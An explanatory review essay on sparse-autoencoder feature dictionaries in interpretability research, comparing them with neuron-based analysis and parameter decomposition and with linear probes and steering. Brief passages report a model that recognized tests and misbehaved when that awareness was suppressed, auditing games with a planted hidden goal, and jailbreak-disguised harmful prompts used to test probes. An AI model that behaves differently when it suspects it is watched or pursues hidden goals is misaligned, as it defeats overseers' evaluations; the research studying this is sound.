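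Absorption is hard to notice because every word that activates the S latent begins with S. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent that usually detects S-words does not activate on "short". When they removed a latent specific to "short", the odds that the network would give the right first letter, relative to a typical wrong one, fell by a factor of more than 400. No other latent had nearly as large an effect. Across many dictionaries, absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. These tests covered only first letters and relied on thresholds set by hand.

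Training can also reward splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one feature. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, they found the order of the two names spread over at least ten latents, most of which had no clear meaning. So when a larger dictionary splits a concept into finer ones, the network may not make those distinctions. Like extra epicycles, the new latents can improve the fit without predicting anything else.

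A dictionary that is too small has the opposite problem, which researchers call hedging. It merges features that often occur together.

### Changing the width or the random seed

If latents were the network's own units, a larger dictionary should mostly add units that a smaller one had missed. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, as Shi and colleagues describe. Adding all the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary cut the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But many latents in large dictionaries also seem to be compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it explained 55% of their variance with only about four parts per direction. This does not show that the network uses those parts, because the result concerns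 only the dictionary's directions.

Researchers can also keep the width fixed and change only the random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 this way and counted two latents as the same if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share only to about 8%.

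The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the network's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they covered nearly the same subspace (a set of directions that includes every combination of its members). Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but learned different directions within it on each run. Those latents reappeared only about 25% of the time, whereas features outside the plane almost always reappeared.

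This is a plausible explanation for GPT-2 too, but by their measure the shared subspace there has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation. Finding it therefore narrows down the units much less than finding a plane would. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that training details affect which directions an SAE finds within such a subspace more than they affect the subspace itself.

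Checking for stability does detect one failure that descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, yet many still had descriptions that scored well. But a stable latent can still be wrong. Absorption results from the training objective, which is the same in every run, so an absorbing latent could reappear each time, just as the same anomaly appeared in both Pioneer spacecraft.

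### Days, months and character counts

A dictionary assigns each feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and that these circles affect the models' answers. In two of the models, according to Shi and colleagues, replacing only the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The experiment does not show that the models do calendar arithmetic by rotating around the circle, though this would be convenient because moving forward two days would be the same rotation from any starting day. GPT-2 small has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

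Engels concludes that the circles refute the view that all features are one-dimensional. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers another explanation. Suppose a network has twelve separate features, one per month, and neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, then, leaving aside what all the months share, the best linear summary in two dimensions puts month k at

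(cos 30°k, sin 30°k).

These twelve points lie on a circle, although every feature is one-dimensional. Data with other patterns of correlation can produce a figure of eight or a sphere. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) similarly attributes the circles found for cyclic time, and the curved maps found for places, to regularities in how words occur together.

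If the circle of days represents one continuous quantity, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found no such meaning in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a direction that did represent time of day shifted it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

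Earlier work had found that the model's answers change smoothly as researchers move an activation around the circle. Gupta and colleagues saw this only when they intervened close to the output. When they intervened at an early layer, the answers changed in steps.

These results suggest seven distinct states arranged in a circle, which a dictionary with one latent per day might describe quite well. But days are discrete, and a continuous quantity might behave differently. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that a language model represents its running count of characters along a curve. Features for nearby counts overlap, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for even more distant counts overlap again, as one would expect if many positions had to fit into a few dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe the model as using the curve in its computation,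 which makes the character count a better example of a curved feature than the days are.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how five SAE designs represent such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. As with the circle earlier, a few latents could together cover all the dimensions a curve occupies, or many latents could tile it, each responding to one stretch. The SAEs showed an untidy mixture of the two. They used many more latents than a curve has dimensions, and many of these latents overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

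Bhalla and colleagues think such curves help explain why latents change with the random seed, because latents can tile the same curve in many equally good ways.

### Have the repairs predicted anything new?

Researchers have proposed repairs for most of these faults. By Lakatos's standard, a repair is progressive only if it also succeeds at something it was not designed to do.

**Matryoshka SAEs**, named after Russian nesting dolls, require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then require a larger group that includes them to do the same, and so on. This encourages general features such as "begins with S" to keep their own latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, reports that Matryoshka SAEs did well at detecting concepts and separating them from one another, even though they looked worse on older measures. This is some evidence of progress,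 but Shi and colleagues describe a later audit that found two of the benchmark's eight measures unreliable. Matryoshka was also one of the three designs that recovered under a tenth of Korznikov's artificial features.

An SAE that is allowed too few active latents can reduce its error by merging features. Suppose two features at right angles are on together half the time and each is on alone a quarter of the time. If only one latent can be active at once, a dictionary of the two true directions has an average squared error of 0.5. Replacing one of them with the direction midway between the two reduces the error to 0.125. Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso conclude that many SAEs in common use allow too few active latents. But when Korznikov and colleagues used the right setting, three of their four designs still failed to recover the true features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, allowing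 more active latents increased the share of unstable ones.

As the earlier example showed, training an SAE to preserve the network's output can reduce the number of latents it needs. But Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained only in this way learned different features from different random seeds, while those also trained to match activations in later layers were stable. Engels instead kept the SAE fixed and retrained the network around it, which removed 30–55% of the harm that inserting the SAE did to the network's predictions. This may be useful in practice, but because it changes the network to fit the dictionary, it cannot show that the dictionary correctly described the original network.

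Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAE runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained about as much variance. It was also competitive on the *SAEBench* tests, but showed no clear gain beyond stability.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each one is. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, whereas comparing the latents' directions did not. It also revealed a curve nobody had been looking for, representing how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

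Grouping has the best claim of these repairs to have predicted something new, and researchers could test the new curve by changing the activation along it and observing what the network outputs. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping a workaround, because it depends on how cleanly the SAE has divided the curve. Grouping also changes the ontology, since the proposed unit is now the curve and the latents are only a way to find it.

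## Is there a better account of the units of a neural network?

Feature dictionaries now have two serious alternatives. One treats the network's own neurons as its units, and the other splits the network's weights into simple parts. Each does something that dictionaries could not, but neither yet accounts for everything that dictionaries leave out.

### Did researchers misread the evidence against neurons?

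Researchers built feature dictionaries because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and the median neuron in its small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project that year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used.

Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that neurons are legible after all and that the field had misread the founding evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. His employer would benefit if he is right. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI discussed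 acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is also retracting conclusions he helped establish.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found a car feature that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was saving space by storing the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, and they published the circuit as an example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. This undermines the example because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature in superposition is useful only to the extent that its value can be recovered. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind. The car circuit was a single unreplicated observation and, like the sightings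 of Vulcan, it persuaded more people than it should have.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was also influential, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most jumbled neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

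The comparison of sizes is Cammarata's best evidence, because the two accounts predicted different results. It does not show that superposition never happens, since Elhage and colleagues produced it in their toy networks. A legible new network also does not prove that the old one was legible, so Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He reports that they spread into neighbouring concepts rather than unrelated ones.

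He calls this recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake these patterns for an arbitrary mixture. But the idea could also make an arbitrary mixture seem related, because a long enough chain of associations connects almost any two things. The order in which a neuron comes to detect its patterns is a better test. Researchers can check that order in copies of the network saved during training, which provide evidence independent of the finished neuron.

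Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He describes the audits as preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects newer networks, better tools and a different way of counting.

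### Testing neurons in language models

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

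Tigges and colleagues next traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped these connections into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A model given a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing that neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

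The 95% is the least impressive of these results. Random text is an easy comparison, and SAEs with partly random weights scored almost as well as trained ones on a similar test. The result on new text is much better evidence, because it shows that the descriptions hold for inputs nobody had used to write them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They revisited three objections to using neurons as units, namely that one neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Earlier work had mostly studied what activates a neuron, but they studied what it adds to the network's activity, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. They interpreted that vector with the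 Jacobian lens.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the difference. It is active for prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The third objection was partly right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

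The 1% figure would leave out a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because the neuron never adds both at once. Cammarata's estimate would also leave it out, because he counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The Jacobian lens could also miss a contribution that no single word describes.

Some of the support comes from outside both companies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace circuits directly. Older networks may be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons explained the image network AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. AlexNet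 predates the improvements that Cammarata credits with making neurons legible.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

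| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. The SAEs that He and colleagues compared used 80 or 160 latents. The comparison is rough, because replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions often raises the loss by more than 2.9%. Still, a calculation can involve too many neurons to follow, even if each one is easy to describe.

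inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one group of neurons untouched, the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18%, although 12% would have been enough if they had ranked all the neurons together.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which groups similar tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, and has invited Goodfire to respond. These criticisms concern sparsity and don't test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

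### Where superposition could remain

Even if neurons are clean, the network could use superposition elsewhere. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. This vector has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. For example, a small model with four layers of 3,072 neurons has 12,288 neurons but may have a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. The neurons' output vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some must interfere.

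*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes this middle position. Linsefors expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise, and doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result consistent with her view, which is that for certain families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute new features than to store them.

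This would explain how both sides could have good evidence. Researchers have trained many SAEs on the residual stream, where superposition is most plausible, while Cammarata and Goodfire studied neurons. It would also mean that we still need a way to interpret the residual stream, even if neurons are legible.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents evidence against treating either a dictionary latent's direction or a neuron's output vector as a single concept. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when he adds it at four different strengths. If a direction had one meaning, changing its strength should change only how much of that meaning is present. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. But he found these vectors by searching for them,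 so they may be unlike anything in the network's ordinary activity.

### Splitting the weights

A network's weights determine how it calculates its activations, so parameter decomposition looks for the network's units in the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun, Linsefors and colleagues applied a new version of this method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Several of them work at Goodfire.

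A weight matrix W turns an activation x into the output Wx. VPD rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the parts fail to cover, and training keeps it small. Each part measures how far x points along its vector v, then adds that amount of its vector u to the output. For example, if v·x = 3, the part adds 3u.

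A second network estimates each part's causal importance on every token, from 0 to 1. If a part's importance is 0, removing some or all of it should leave the model's final predictions unchanged. Training favors decompositions in which few parts are important at a time and removing the others preserves the predictions.

The predictions have to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, not just when all of them are removed together. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so VPD has to treat both as important.

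The same rule makes VPD less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow ones. For example, ten parts could each do the same job, with a different one marked important on each input. Keeping only the marked part would give the right output, but if the other nine also respond to that input, switching them back on would make the output up to ten times too large. There are too many combinations of parts to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues test random ones and use an optimizer to search for the most damaging.

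VPD runs that were allowed between half and four times the main run's 38,912 parts all ended with only about 6,500–7,000 live parts, meaning parts that became active at least once per million tokens. Accuracy and sparsity also stayed about the same. (The main run has 9,972 live parts by a different threshold, of which about 205 are active per token.) In transcoders, by contrast, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

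This is the best evidence for parameter decomposition, because VPD left its extra capacity unused instead of dividing concepts more finely. Showing that the parts themselves stay the same would be stronger evidence, since two runs could find the same number of parts but different ones.

VPD also works on attention layers, which move information between tokens and have been hard for dictionaries to decompose. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and researchers have usually studied them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found two parts that together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced that attention, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. The two parts are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and an SAE tends to leave activity this constant in its residual.

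### The combinations that still break it

VPD also leaves a residual. With only the parts that VPD marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8–12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of the parts marked as unimportant can also do a great deal of damage. The table shows the KL divergence when an optimizer took more and more steps to find the worst combination. KL divergence measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, and is 0 if they do not change.

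| Optimizer steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

At 0.83, a typical token that the original model would choose has less than half its former probability (e^(−0.83) ≈ 0.44). At 40.2, the predictions are almost unrelated to the original model's.

Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust, but not perfectly robust. An optimizer can add up tiny effects from many parts that hardly matter, so requiring perfect robustness could rule out a decomposition that is accurate for nearly every purpose. They suggest requiring robustness only to the changes that researchers are likely to make. This is reasonable, but unless someone sets a limit in advance, no amount of damage would show that the decomposition is wrong.

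It is also unclear how well the method scales. *Weights Read and Write Features (2026)* describes VPD runs on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. Dropping two training terms, including the one that makes parts removable, made the parts more interpretable but less useful for editing the weights. The paper therefore leaves open whether researchers can obtain modular parts in models of this size.

### Do the rivals pass?

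A better framework should first match the successes of the old one. Neurons do fairly well by this test, since Arora and colleagues traced circuits with them as sparsely as with SAEs. VPD's parts were about as interpretable as transcoder latents when an AI judge had to pick the odd one out from a set of examples, if the researchers ignored parts of low importance. But VPD has matched dictionaries in detail only on a small model, whereas companies have trained dictionaries on some of their largest models.

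Neither rival clearly accounts for what dictionaries leave out. A complete list of neuron activations trivially has no residual, because the neurons are part of the network. Neurons also do not cover attention. VPD's constantly active parts may account for some of the dense activity that SAEs miss, but VPD also loses accuracy, which suggests that it misses something too.

A more direct test is possible because the residual stream is an exact sum of contributions from the neurons, the attention layers and the input. Researchers could calculate which of these produce the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct. If most of it comes from a few strongly active neurons, the dictionary is probably missing features. If it comes from weak activations of thousands of neurons, adding features is unlikely to help much.

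Both rivals have led to some successful new predictions. Goodfire's descriptions led to text that activated neurons unusually strongly, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also uses neurons as detectors and steering tools. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one part by hand, which altered the model's predictions of emoticons as they intended. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, retraining worked better when the author changed only the one part whose description mentioned nothing but German. Dictionaries also allow such edits, but they act on activations, while these edits change the model's weights.

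The evidence therefore favours neurons as the units for the layers that contain them, and parameter decomposition seems the most promising approach to attention. Neither has replaced dictionaries for the residual stream. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects a similar division, but with groups of directions in the residual stream instead of single latents. Researchers would then need rules for translating between the three kinds of unit, because a single calculation passes through all three parts of the network.

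## Is a feature dictionary worth keeping as a tool if its account is wrong?

Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics for most calculations, although Einstein's theories replaced Newton's account of space, time and gravity. For an object moving at 30 km/s, Newton's formula for momentum is too low by about v²/2c², or five parts in a billion. Engineers can ignore an error that small, and they know its size because they can calculate it from the better theory. Nobody can calculate a feature dictionary's error this way, so researchers have instead compared dictionaries with simpler methods on practical tasks. The simpler methods have usually performed better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

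### Detecting harmful requests

A linear probe is the standard way to detect a known property in a network's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, then fit w and b so that w·x + b is positive when the activation x comes from an example with the property and negative otherwise. An SAE probe uses the strengths of a few latents in place of x.

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with linear probes in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe on their model, Gemma 2 9B, has 3,584 weights, and they had only 4,046 training examples, so it could easily overfit. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have overfit less.

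The task was to recognize prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The team disguised some of these prompts with jailbreaks, instructions designed to get past a model's refusals. In other prompts, they kept the harmful text but made the request harmless, for example by asking only for its word count. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that had not appeared in training.

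The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts, and the best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on prompts like those in training but lost more accuracy than it did on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The SAEs did help in one way, by showing the team that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. This helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

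### A broader comparison

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with standard methods on 113 datasets. Two of the DeepMind researchers also co-wrote this study. The tasks included telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page and whether the second half of a text followed logically from the first.

For each dataset, they chose the best of five standard methods on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another. They then added SAE probes to the five methods and repeated the procedure. The difference in accuracy shows how much SAE probes would help someone who already has the standard methods.

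SAEs lose some information, so Kantamneni and colleagues expected them to help mainly where good data were scarce. They trained probes on as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, mislabeled up to half the examples, and tested the probes on data from a different source. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and newer SAE designs were not significantly better than older ones.

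Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but that several early successes shrank or disappeared when the researchers improved the standard methods or the comparison. SAE probes seemed to win on mislabelled data only because the researchers had picked the winner by its test score, a version of the look-elsewhere effect. In another experiment, SAE probes that used every token of a text, instead of only the last, won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When a standard method could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

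### What losing to a probe shows

A little algebra explains why linear probes are hard to beat. Suppose an SAE probe gives latent i the weight aᵢ, and the SAE's encoder computes that latent's strength as eᵢ·x + bᵢ whenever it is active. As long as the same latents stay active, the probe's score is

Σ aᵢ(eᵢ·x + bᵢ) = (Σ aᵢeᵢ)·x + constant.

An SAE probe is a linear probe whose weight vector w must be a combination of a few encoder directions. Apart from any benefit from latents switching on and off, it can outperform an ordinary linear probe only if that restriction prevents mistakes. In these experiments, the restriction mostly discarded useful information.

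Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiments do not test whether SAEs have found a network's units. Even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, and a reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post gave several reasons why. The network might not represent the property being probed for at the layer studied, or at all. It might also build the property out of many features, while the SAE probe can use only a few. In each case, a linear probe can still combine many weakly related directions into a good guess. Someone replying to this reader agreed that the results are consistent with SAEs describing the network's concepts correctly, but pointed out that SAEs are then less useful to people who want to detect concepts they have chosen themselves.

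This defends the theory well, but not the tool. A latent might represent a concept that nearly matches "harmful intent" as people label it, and fail on exactly the prompts where the two differ. One commenter on the DeepMind results suggested that predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a fairer test. If latents are the units a network uses, they should have a greater advantage in predicting its behaviour than in predicting labels that people chose. The DeepMind team admitted it could not tell whether the network lacked a single concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to learn it.

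### Steering

Steering means changing a network's activations, usually by adding a direction to them, to change its output in a chosen way. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared methods of steering Gemma 2 models and of detecting concepts in them. Telling the model what to do in a prompt steered best, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

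A practical case from 2025 had a similar result. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that SAEs did no better here than this simple steering direction, although years of work on SAEs had been partly meant to find cleaner directions.

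Part of the difficulty is choosing which latent to use. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two transcoder latents that are both active on the word "green" and both promote green-related words. When a model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent feeds into others that produce colour codes for web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

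Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. They asked a separate language model to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the one that steered. In the table, a score of 0 means the right latent always ranked first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average position of the right latent |
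|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it directly favours | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later latents it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The groups were deliberately hard, but the first row is still concerning because researchers usually describe a latent by the passages that activate it. Knowing what a latent affects helps somewhat. Goel and colleagues did not compare their chosen latents with prompting or other steering methods, so their result does not show how much better selection would narrow the gap in AxBench.

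### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a property they have not thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the mixed record of feature dictionaries. They suggest that dictionaries may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. They propose uses in auditing AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

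SAEs have tended to succeed at discovery. Nanda and colleagues credit them with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead without saying so. In the two probing studies, SAEs were most useful for exposing flaws in the data. Kantamneni and Engels found a latent that picked out ungrammatical sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. They could eventually find the same flaws with ordinary probes, but only with considerably more effort.

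For discovery, though, SAEs should be compared with other exploratory methods, such as clustering, searching text by its meaning, or reading what a model writes. SAEs have not clearly beaten these. Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which they gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was also a good method.

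Marks sees another use for dictionaries, between discovery and detection. A classifier trained to predict professions from short biographies may learn to use gender as a cue if all the nurses in its training examples are women. Someone who suspects this cannot easily train a probe for gender alone, because gender and profession always go together in these examples. With an SAE, they can read the descriptions of the latents the classifier relies on and switch off those that concern gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully on a dataset of biographies.

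Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. But he still thinks the argument for it holds, because some unwanted cues don't correspond to words that researchers could delete. For example, a model that outputs what people already believe and one that outputs its own conclusions may give the same answers on all the available data. Someone replied by asking whether this problem would arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting data that separate the two. Nobody has yet shown a realistic case in which an SAE succeeds at this and simpler methods fail.

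### Newer tools for the same jobs

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that also needs no labels but outputs ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. The design resembles an SAE, except that the information passes through a written description instead of a short list of active latents, so it does not require features to be single directions.

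Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a version of the auditing game in which auditors looked for a model's hidden motivation without access to the training data that had produced it. They found the motivation 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This result is directly relevant to Peng and colleagues' argument because a hidden motivation is the kind of unknown that dictionaries are supposed to reveal. But this was a single artificial test run by the tool's developers, and auditors using the tool still failed at least 85% of the time.

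The descriptions can also be false. Some mention details that were not in the text, such as a white jacket. Readers can check those against the text, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activation, so, as with dictionaries, a close fit doesn't guarantee a true description. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by independent methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads, so it can't be used to monitor long conversations in full.

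Neurons take much less compute to use than a dictionary, since they come with the network and need no further training. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They could be useful in these ways even if Cammarata is wrong that neurons are a network's true units, but if he is right, they rival dictionaries as a theory as well as a tool.

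### What the laboratories decided

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025 because of doubts about both the theory and its usefulness. SAEs missed some features, merged some and absorbed others, and the team doubted that a network has one true set of concepts to find. SAEs had also done worse than other methods at probing, steering and removing unwanted knowledge, and most of their clear successes were in narrow or contrived settings. The team thought a major advance in interpretability should have been easier to find a use for. It did not call SAEs useless or rule out returning to them, and it warned that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

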